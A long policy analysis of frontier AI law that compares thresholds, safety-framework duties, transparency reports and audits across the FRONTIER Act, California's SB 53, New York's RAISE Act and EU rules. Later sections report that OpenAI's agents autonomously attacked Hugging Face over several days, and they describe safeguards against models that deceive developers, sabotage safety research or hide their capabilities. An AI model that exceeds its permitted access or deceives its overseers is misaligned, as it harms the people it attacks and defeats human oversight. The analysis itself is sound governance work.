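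Silicon Valley Bank shows the opposite risk. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the old threshold but less than the new one. It failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw their money faster than it could pay. A Federal Reserve review estimated that, under the earlier rules, the bank would have had about 9% less in liquid assets than required in December 2022. The review also blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors, so the higher threshold was not the only cause. The Federal Reserve also had the power to apply stricter rules to a bank of that size but had chosen lighter ones.

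This case is directly relevant to the FRONTIER Act, which would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Regulated companies notice the costs of a low threshold every year and lobby against it, while the harm from a high threshold may not appear until something fails. Even if Congress let officials lower the thresholds, the Federal Reserve's record suggests that they might not.

### Counting users

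The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers illegal content and other harms on online platforms. It puts extra duties, including yearly risk assessments and independent audits, on "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months, and the European Commission must designate those above the threshold. If a platform stays below it for a year, the Commission must end the designation, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in 2025.

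The fashion retailer Zalando was among the first 17 platforms designated, in April 2023, according to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*. More than 83 million people a month used its site. But Zalando sells its own stock there alongside other merchants' goods, and only the other merchants' part counts as an online platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated from the value of those merchants' sales that this part had about 30 million users, well below the threshold.

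The EU's General Court rejected Zalando's estimate on 3 September 2025. Visitors count if they see information from an outside seller, even if they buy nothing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen such information. When Zalando and another merchant sold the same item, both used a single product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing details such as the size. The Commission was therefore entitled to count every visitor.

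Zalando appealed in November. It complains, among other things, that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The court's approach still seems sensible, since Zalando designed the website and held the data. An AI law could use a similar rule, letting the regulator count all of a training run's compute if the developer claimed that part of it should not count but had kept no records showing how large that part was.

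Amazon argued that the threshold violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. It did not dispute its numbers, and Pingen's *GC* (2025) noted that it had itself reported more than 45 million users. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025), the court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom and could be expensive, but found them justified. It held that legislators had broad discretion and that it was not arbitrary to treat platforms differently according to how many people they could expose to illegal content. SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon intended to appeal.

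The ruling should help the Commission if a provider challenges the compute threshold in the EU AI Act, although an American court would apply different constitutional law. Compute is also less closely tied to harm than user numbers are. A platform with 100 million users can clearly expose more people to a dangerous product than one with a million, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

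Even users are hard to count. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm A&L Goodbody, points out that the Commission never adopted an official counting method, so platforms use different ones and their figures are not necessarily comparable. The General Court held that the rule was still clear enough, because each platform must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. But a week later the court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. An AI law with a compute threshold should therefore specify early, in a binding rule, how to count operations.

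### ByteDance and the gatekeeper presumption

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, is the EU's law on competition in digital markets. It places duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses can hardly avoid if they want to reach customers. To designate a gatekeeper, the Commission has to find that a company has a significant impact on the EU market, provides an important gateway between businesses and users, and has an entrenched position or soon will. Because these judgements could take years, the law presumes that a company meets each criterion if it passes a numerical threshold.

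| Requirement | When the law presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

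A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission may reject the argument quickly unless it "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, in which case the Commission may open a longer investigation.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried this in July 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, so it met the first requirement only because of its market value, which it said came mainly from its business in China. The Commission designated ByteDance anyway on 5 September, and the General Court upheld the decision in July 2024.

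The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) sets out what a company must show to defeat the presumption. Low turnover alone is not enough, because turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, and accepting low turnover as a rebuttal would in effect require a company to exceed both. The evidence need not consist of figures, but it must relate directly to the thresholds. Arguments about the economic efficiency of the company's conduct are irrelevant. The court required evidence showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in question, and rejected ByteDance's position that mere doubts should be enough for an investigation.

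ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers argued that the presumptions applied to fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched giants. The Commission replied that the law was meant to apply before a platform became untouchable. On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. But Schrepel (2026) cautioned in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the court had asked Biondi to address only part of ByteDance's case.

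Companies sometimes rebut the presumption. On the day it designated ByteDance, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways, although all three met the thresholds. Apple argued that its Safari browser was three services, one each for phones, tablets and computers, but the Commission treated them as one.

Like General Electric, Meta had a designation lifted after changing what concerned the regulator. It took steps to stop businesses from selling to consumers on Facebook Marketplace, and in April 2025 the Commission ended Marketplace's designation because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users.

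Much of the EU AI Act's rebuttal procedure comes from the DMA, but the Act omits the word "manifestly", so its standard for rebuttal may be slightly lower. If the Commission wrongly excuses a platform under the DMA, some businesses pay too much or lose customers before it can investigate again, whereas somebody may use a wrongly excused dangerous model in an attack in that time.

### The British alternative

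Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must investigate each company before giving it "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. Only companies with global turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion are eligible, and exceeding either threshold creates no presumption that a company qualifies. The CMA must find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, looking at least five years ahead. It normally has nine months to complete the investigation, and a designation lasts five years.

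The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025. More than 90% of searches in Britain were made on Google. The decision covered the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but left out its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Later that month the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms.

None of these decisions immediately required the companies to do anything different. The CMA writes conduct requirements for each company separately and consults on them first. It proposed its first set for Google in January 2026, a year after the investigation began.

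Rules of this kind would have some appeal for AI, because a developer that publishes its weights needs different safeguards from one that keeps them on its own servers, and a regulator could write rules for each. But earlier designations show that such rules take a long time.

| Company or service | Procedure | Start | Designation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | FSOC evaluation | July 2013 | December 2014 | 17 months |
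| Zalando | DSA user threshold | February 2023 (deadline for first user numbers) | April 2023 | 2 months |
| TikTok | DMA presumption | July 2023 | September 2023 | 2 months |
| Apple's iPadOS | DMA investigation, below the user threshold | September 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Google search in Britain | CMA investigation | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |

Decisions based on a threshold took about two months, while the others took at least eight. Google's share of searches hardly changes in nine months, so the CMA loses little by waiting. At the growth rate Epoch AI projected, the largest AI training run would roughly triple in size in that time. An AI law could avoid this problem by imposing basic duties automatically and letting the regulator add rules for individual developers later.

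### Whether designation helped the companies

Critics of Dodd-Frank feared that investors would expect the government to rescue designated companies. Lenders might then charge those companies less, giving them an advantage over smaller rivals. But for the designated non-banks, any such benefit seems to have been smaller than the burden of designation, since MetLife spent years in court fighting its designation and General Electric was glad to lose its own.

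The evidence from banks is less clear. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, compared borrowing costs using 42 statistical models. In all of them, large banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half the models showed large banks paying more, but most models predicted that the advantage would return in another crisis. The study measured the effect of size, so it cannot show how designation itself affected borrowing costs.

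Governments have also rescued companies without designating them. The US government rescued AIG two years before Dodd-Frank became law. Silicon Valley Bank was below the $250 billion threshold, but when it failed in 2023, regulators protected all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit, though not its shareholders.

A similar expectation could grow around an AI developer if hospitals, banks and government agencies came to depend on its models. That dependence would be the main cause, and a duty to publish a safety framework would add little. The DSA and DMA give no sign that designation benefits companies either, since Amazon, Zalando, ByteDance and Meta all went to court to avoid it.

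## The duty to publish and follow a safety framework

The central duty in current American law on frontier AI is to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. California already imposes this duty on large frontier developers, and New York will from January 2027. The duty makes a company's own promises legally binding, so its strictness depends largely on what the company chose to promise.

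### What a framework must contain

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. Among other things, a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, and what safeguards it then applies. One such threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. These risk thresholds are separate from the compute and revenue thresholds that bring a company under the law.

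The developer must also explain how it reviews the results before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover incident response, internal governance, risks from internal use, the use of recognised standards, and how the developer updates the document.

The same ten subjects appear in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed its final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" seem more useful, because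 they give New York's attorney general an argument against a framework that covers every subject only in general terms. Gluck also points out that neither statute requires any particular test.

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act has nine items, while California's law has ten. It leaves out California's separate item on applying safeguards, yet a later item requires the developer to review "such mitigation" before deciding whether to use a model, as if the missing item were still there. The bill defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a developer could hardly omit safeguards altogether. Even so, Congress should restore the item, because the safeguards are what reduce the danger.

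The EU's version is more detailed. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers have to show this in another way.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They also commit not to proceed with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, a commitment that no American statute requires.

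| Subject | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act, section 4 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Developer chooses them | Developer chooses them | Developer sets measurable tiers based on capabilities |
| Assessment | Against the developer's thresholds | Against the developer's thresholds | Must cover at least four named risks |
| Mitigation | Safeguards that depend on the results | No separate item | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them |
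| Security of weights | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of nonpublic weights | A stated security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state attackers |
| Governance | Practices that ensure the company carries out the framework | The same | Defined responsibilities and adequate resources |
| Who sees the document | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department gets the full text | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where risk management requires it |

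The last row shows a weakness in California's law, which doesn't require developers to send the state the full text of documents they redact. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit the full text, so officials could check whether a redaction protects a real secret or hides an embarrassing gap.

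### The report on each model

A framework covers the whole company and might change only once a year. A transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish it before or when deploying that model. Outsiders can use the two together to compare what the company promised with what it did.

SB 53 requires only a short report from most frontier developers. The report must give a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. The statute requires these summaries only from large developers, although the Future of Privacy Forum's account suggests that every frontier developer owes them. Developer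 B, the investor-funded laboratory from the earlier comparison, is not a large developer, so it would not have to report whether its model can help someone build a weapon.

The FRONTIER Act merges the two lists and applies the result to every frontier developer. However, the items on risk refer to assessments made under the developer's framework, and B would have no framework because it is outside the large tier. B could probably comply by reporting no assessments. Congress could fix this by requiring the basic tier to report any assessment of catastrophic risk, whether or not it was made under a framework.

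Many companies already publish a "system card" with each model, a long document about its abilities, tests and safeguards. SB 53 accepts a system card in place of a separate report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* is the card for a coding model released in February 2026. It explains that OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level defined in the company's framework, even though OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The framework specifies which safeguards a High rating requires, so anyone could ask whether OpenAI had applied them, and an advocacy group did so within days.

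SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models that a company deploys, which it defines as making them available to a third party. The public may therefore know nothing for months about a company's most capable model if the company uses it only internally.

### Who sets the standard

Under SB 53 and RAISE, each developer writes its own safety standard and the state enforces it. The best reason for this arrangement is that developers know the most about their models and the methods for testing them are still changing. A test fixed in regulations this year might be useless next year. Companies can also try different safeguards and adopt those that work well elsewhere.

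Critics reply that a company with a financial interest in weak rules should not write them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes this case in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and wants them to contribute to the standards, but it would have the government decide what every framework must contain.

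The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. A Commerce Department under secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering each of the bill's subjects, within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them every year. Existing large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a framework, which leaves them about six months to adapt if the under secretary issues the requirements on time. The 180-day deadline is optimistic, given how long agencies usually take to consult the public and finish a rule. If the department missed it, developers would still have to publish a framework, using only the bill's own list of subjects.

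The bill doesn't specify how demanding the minimum must be. An official could require only a section on each subject, or could require each risk threshold to refer to a specific test result. A new administration could switch from one to the other, as happened with the criteria for designating non-bank financial companies.

ARI's blueprint better illustrates what useful minimum content might be. Each framework would cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. In each area, the developer would explain how it tests for the risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also state which model behaviour or test results would oblige it to act, and when it would notify the federal authorities. The developer would also have to set out the conditions for stopping development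 or deployment and name an officer responsible for carrying out the framework.

These requirements mostly govern a framework's form, which is much easier to regulate than the level of safety itself. A regulator can require that a threshold be measurable without knowing where it should be set, so such rules are feasible even while experts disagree about safety.

ARI would also bar the government from lowering the standard once set. Technical requirements could loosen as safety research advances, but the public's margin of safety could never shrink. This would protect against lobbying, though it assumes that someone can measure that margin and compare it from year to year. A regulator that could never lower a standard it had set too high might also start with a weak one.

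### Why vague promises pay

Suppose Developer A promises in its framework to halt training if a model completes 30% of a particular set of hacking exercises. Developer B promises only to "take appropriate steps if cyber risks become significant". Both train models that complete 35% of the exercises, and both continue training. Developer A has plainly broken its framework and therefore the law, but Developer B can argue that it took steps it considered appropriate.

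A's lawyers will notice the difference and may recommend deleting the figure at the next revision. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives an official the power to refuse the change. A duty to follow one's own framework can therefore penalise the company that made the clearest commitment. Before the law existed, a company that broke a precise promise faced some embarrassment, but in California it can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

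Companies also face pressure to make precise commitments and keep them. Large customers may prefer a supplier with precise commitments, employees may object if the company withdraws one, and a framework with too little detail might not count as a description of the company's approach. It is hard to know how strong these pressures are, because the duty has applied for less than a year.

Legislators have tried three remedies. The first is a ban on misleading statements. In California and New York, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it complies with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

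This helps most against a company with a specific framework. If A claims to have followed its 30% rule, the test results can disprove the claim, but the rival's claim of compliance is almost impossible to disprove. The FRONTIER Act's ban is even narrower, covering only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate. It would not cover a false claim in the framework or by the chief executive in an interview, although the bill's annual compliance audit might expose such a claim.

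The second remedy is to make companies explain changes. When a large developer materially modifies its framework, SB 53 and RAISE give it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statutes don't limit which justifications are acceptable, so a company may say it weakened a safeguard because competitors were moving faster, but journalists, customers and legislators still learn about the change and can respond to it. The 30-day delay is a flaw, since a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version, and explain itself almost a month later. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would prevent that with almost no added burden.

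The third remedy, minimum content, is the only one that deals directly with vagueness. If a regulation required every threshold to name a test and a result, A's rival could not have published its sentence about appropriate steps. Legislators could also add the contract-law rule that lets courts interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. A developer that wrote an unclear promise would then have to follow the stricter reading, which would give its lawyers a reason to write precisely. This rule would probably have changed the most prominent dispute under SB 53 so far.

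### Who has published and who has signed

California has no official list of frameworks, because SB 53 requires developers to publish them on their own websites rather than file them with the state. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had all published documents of this kind by the end of 2025. The documents vary greatly in length and precision.

It isn't always clear which of a company's documents the law makes binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and said that its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. This lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary document than it would risk promising in the legal one. It may also let the company withdraw those promises without giving California a justification. The state could argue that SB 53 defines a framework by its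 content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the voluntary policy fits this definition. A simple amendment could settle this by requiring each company to identify everything in its legal framework.

In the EU, about two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, complaining that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

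### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent claim that a developer had breached SB 53. The claim concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

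Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the system card. According to OpenAI, its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

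Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that he did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first on tests of long independent tasks. OpenAI itself has said that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

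California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the claim is public. OpenAI may well have believed its interpretation, and if a court found that belief reasonable, the ban on misleading statements would probably not apply. The law's text has no such exception for the separate duty to comply with the framework, so a case under that duty would depend on what the framework meant.

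The timing of the clarification counts against OpenAI more than the wording does. OpenAI published it along with the model, so it settled the meaning of its own rule just when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. It presented the clarification as an explanation of the existing text. If the clarification changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. The statute gives little guidance on telling an interpretation from a modification, and companies will often prefer to call a change an interpretation.

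The same framework came under scrutiny again in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The framework has a "Critical" level above High, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

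Several safety experts told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*) that the attack seemed to meet this definition. OpenAI did not directly say whether it did, and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading but acknowledged room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones the agents exploited were severe enough. He also noted that these models had worked alone for days, so OpenAI could not easily repeat its February argument about autonomy.

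Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and that the company had paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The framework allowed the release if the required safeguards were in place, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

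A second claim under SB 53 followed within two weeks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This claim would be easier to decide than the first, because a court would have to check whether OpenAI had published the assessments rather than interpret a phrase about autonomy.

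California has since sued OpenAI on other grounds. In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the lawsuit on 16 November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

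The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which are much older and broader areas of law than SB 53. These claims likely appeal to the state partly because it can argue about whether OpenAI's conduct was reasonable without first proving what OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it is strengthening its controls and isolating its tests better.

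### Pledges the companies have changed

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues for federal standards by claiming that the three leading developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have each "walked back or worked around" their safety commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples, and elsewhere says only that companies "allegedly" reinterpreted their requirements, so the claim needs to be checked for each company.

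From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argues that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

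That argument is reasonable, and in exchange the new policy commits Anthropic to regular risk reports and published safety roadmaps. But competitors in this industry are usually close behind, so a pledge that lapses when they are will rarely bind. The argument also supports legislation, since a legal duty to pause would apply to competitors too.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. This weakened the commitment, though with more conditions than in Anthropic's case. Whether OpenAI also worked around its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex is disputed.

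The evidence about Google is weaker. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Critics considered the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the first release was experimental. A delay of a few weeks is less serious than dropping a pledge to pause, but the public was using the model in the meantime.

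In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reached a conclusion like ARI's. It found in its latest safety index that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute gave Anthropic a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta, however, rose from sixth place to fourth.

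Under SB 53, Google would now have to publish its report no later than the release. A release it called experimental would be exempt only if Google made the model available primarily to develop or evaluate it. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI would remain lawful, and at most each company would have to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

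## The duty to accept outside audits and evaluation

Readers of a published framework cannot tell from it whether the company keeps its promises or whether the promises are any good. Some laws and bills therefore require developers to let independent people check. Legislators and companies tend to call all of this auditing, although it covers three different jobs.

Suppose Developer A promises to halt training if a model completes 30% of a set of hacking exercises. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether A ran the exercises, recorded the scores honestly and halted if the model reached the limit. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether 30% was a sensible limit and whether A's safeguards are good enough. In a capability evaluation, testers run the exercises, or harder ones, on the model.

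A company can pass one type of audit or evaluation and fail another. The accounting firm KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit report about two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023. KPMG had checked whether the bank's accounts were fairly stated, and a bank with accurate accounts can still collapse. Similarly, an AI developer could pass an audit of its compliance with its own framework and still be unsafe if that framework was weak.

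### Checking a company against its own promises

The Illinois law requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and assesses its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts this duty with the laws in California and New York, which only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. A developer that hardly uses them can truthfully say so. Cooley (2026) thinks the Illinois law may begin a new phase of AI regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose, and compares its audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act.

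The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the first chamber, requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

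The FRONTIER Act's annual audit requirement for large developers shares much of the Illinois wording but covers less. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the reports on each model and the ban on misleading statements, whereas the federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its framework. However, the federal bill expressly gives the auditor access to staff and computer systems, while the Illinois text mentions only materials. An auditor who can interview engineers is much more likely to learn that they skipped a test.

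Officials would see less than the auditor. Under the Illinois text, the attorney general can ask for the audit report but gets it with the developer's redactions. The federal bill contradicts itself. Its audit provision gives the Commerce Department a redacted report, but its general rule on redactions requires developers to send the department the full text. Congress should make clear that the general rule also applies to audits.

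A compliance audit also gives an advantage to developers that make vague promises. An auditor can fault Developer A if it breaks its 30% rule, but will almost always pass a rival that promised only "appropriate steps". The auditor's separate assessment of internal controls reduces this advantage a little, because the auditor can still fault a company with a vague framework if its safety team is understaffed.

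Audits would probably help most with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a sentence in OpenAI's framework meant. Outsiders have only the published text, but an auditor with access to internal records could find out how OpenAI's staff had understood that sentence before the release.

The Illinois audit requirement uses the same revenue test as California's heavier tier, so it misclassifies the same companies. The retail group with a small AI unit (Developer D) would have to pay for an audit every year, while the investor-funded laboratory with little revenue (Developer B) would not.

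### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act adds an adequacy assessment for very large developers. Licensed independent verification organisations (verifiers) judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

A verifier would first need a licence from the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security. Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, applicants submit a plan setting out their benchmarks and methods, how they would prescribe corrections, how they would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The under secretary has to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the required standard.

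The developer then hires one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes this access as available "at any time", but the bill's phrase is "timely access upon request", which leaves more room for delay. A developer may impose security rules on the verifier only if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential information. The verifier must describe in its report any restriction that materially limits its work.

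The verifier reports at least every six months and covers internal use as well as released models. It sends each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate changes before officials see the findings. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

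Much can change in this industry in six months, so the bill also requires updates. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must submit a supplementary report within seven days. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether someone else can reproduce a result.

If the verifier concludes that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. For lesser failures, the bill requires a developer to respond to the verifier's recommendations but imposes no general duty to carry them out, although the department could add one by regulation.

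The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it strays from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if its methods become obsolete, or if it loses its independence. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified fall below the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to record every doubt. Some of that caution would be useful, but readers might miss the most important recommendations in a very long list.

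The courts would put little pressure on verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A city that lost $2 billion of infrastructure could not sue at all. Some protection is reasonable, because no small firm could insure itself against a catastrophe. But *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting auditors from liability only if they follow established best practices, and without leaving a liability gap. The bill's immunity depends only on whether the verifier held a licence when it made the assessment.

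### Can anyone measure the test?

To apply the bill's test, a verifier must compare the probability and size of a model's benefits with those of its catastrophic risks. Regulators make similar judgements about medicines using trials in which thousands of patients take the drug, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $26 billion in benefits and fears one particular disaster, a pandemic that kills a million people. US agencies have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million, so the disaster would cost $13 trillion. The benefits and the risk balance when

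probability × $13 trillion = $26 billion,

which gives a probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If the true probability is 1 in 50, the expected loss is ten times the benefits. If it is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is a hundredth of the benefits. Competent experts could easily disagree by that much, and the verifier would have no experiment that could settle the matter.

The benefits are uncertain too, partly because the bill sets no baseline for them. If a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, the new model might add only $1.3 billion, and the balance would move to 1 in 10,000. The added risk also depends on the baseline, since a criminal who cannot use this model might use the rival's. Because the test compares total benefits with total risks, it allows a company with more customers to impose more danger on everyone else.

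So nobody can measure this test as written, at least in the difficult cases, but a verifier could still apply it at the extremes. If a model repeatedly fails at steps a novice would need help with to make a pathogen, that particular risk is probably small on any reasonable estimate. If a model gives expert help and a simple trick removes its safeguards, the verifier can object without knowing the exact probability.

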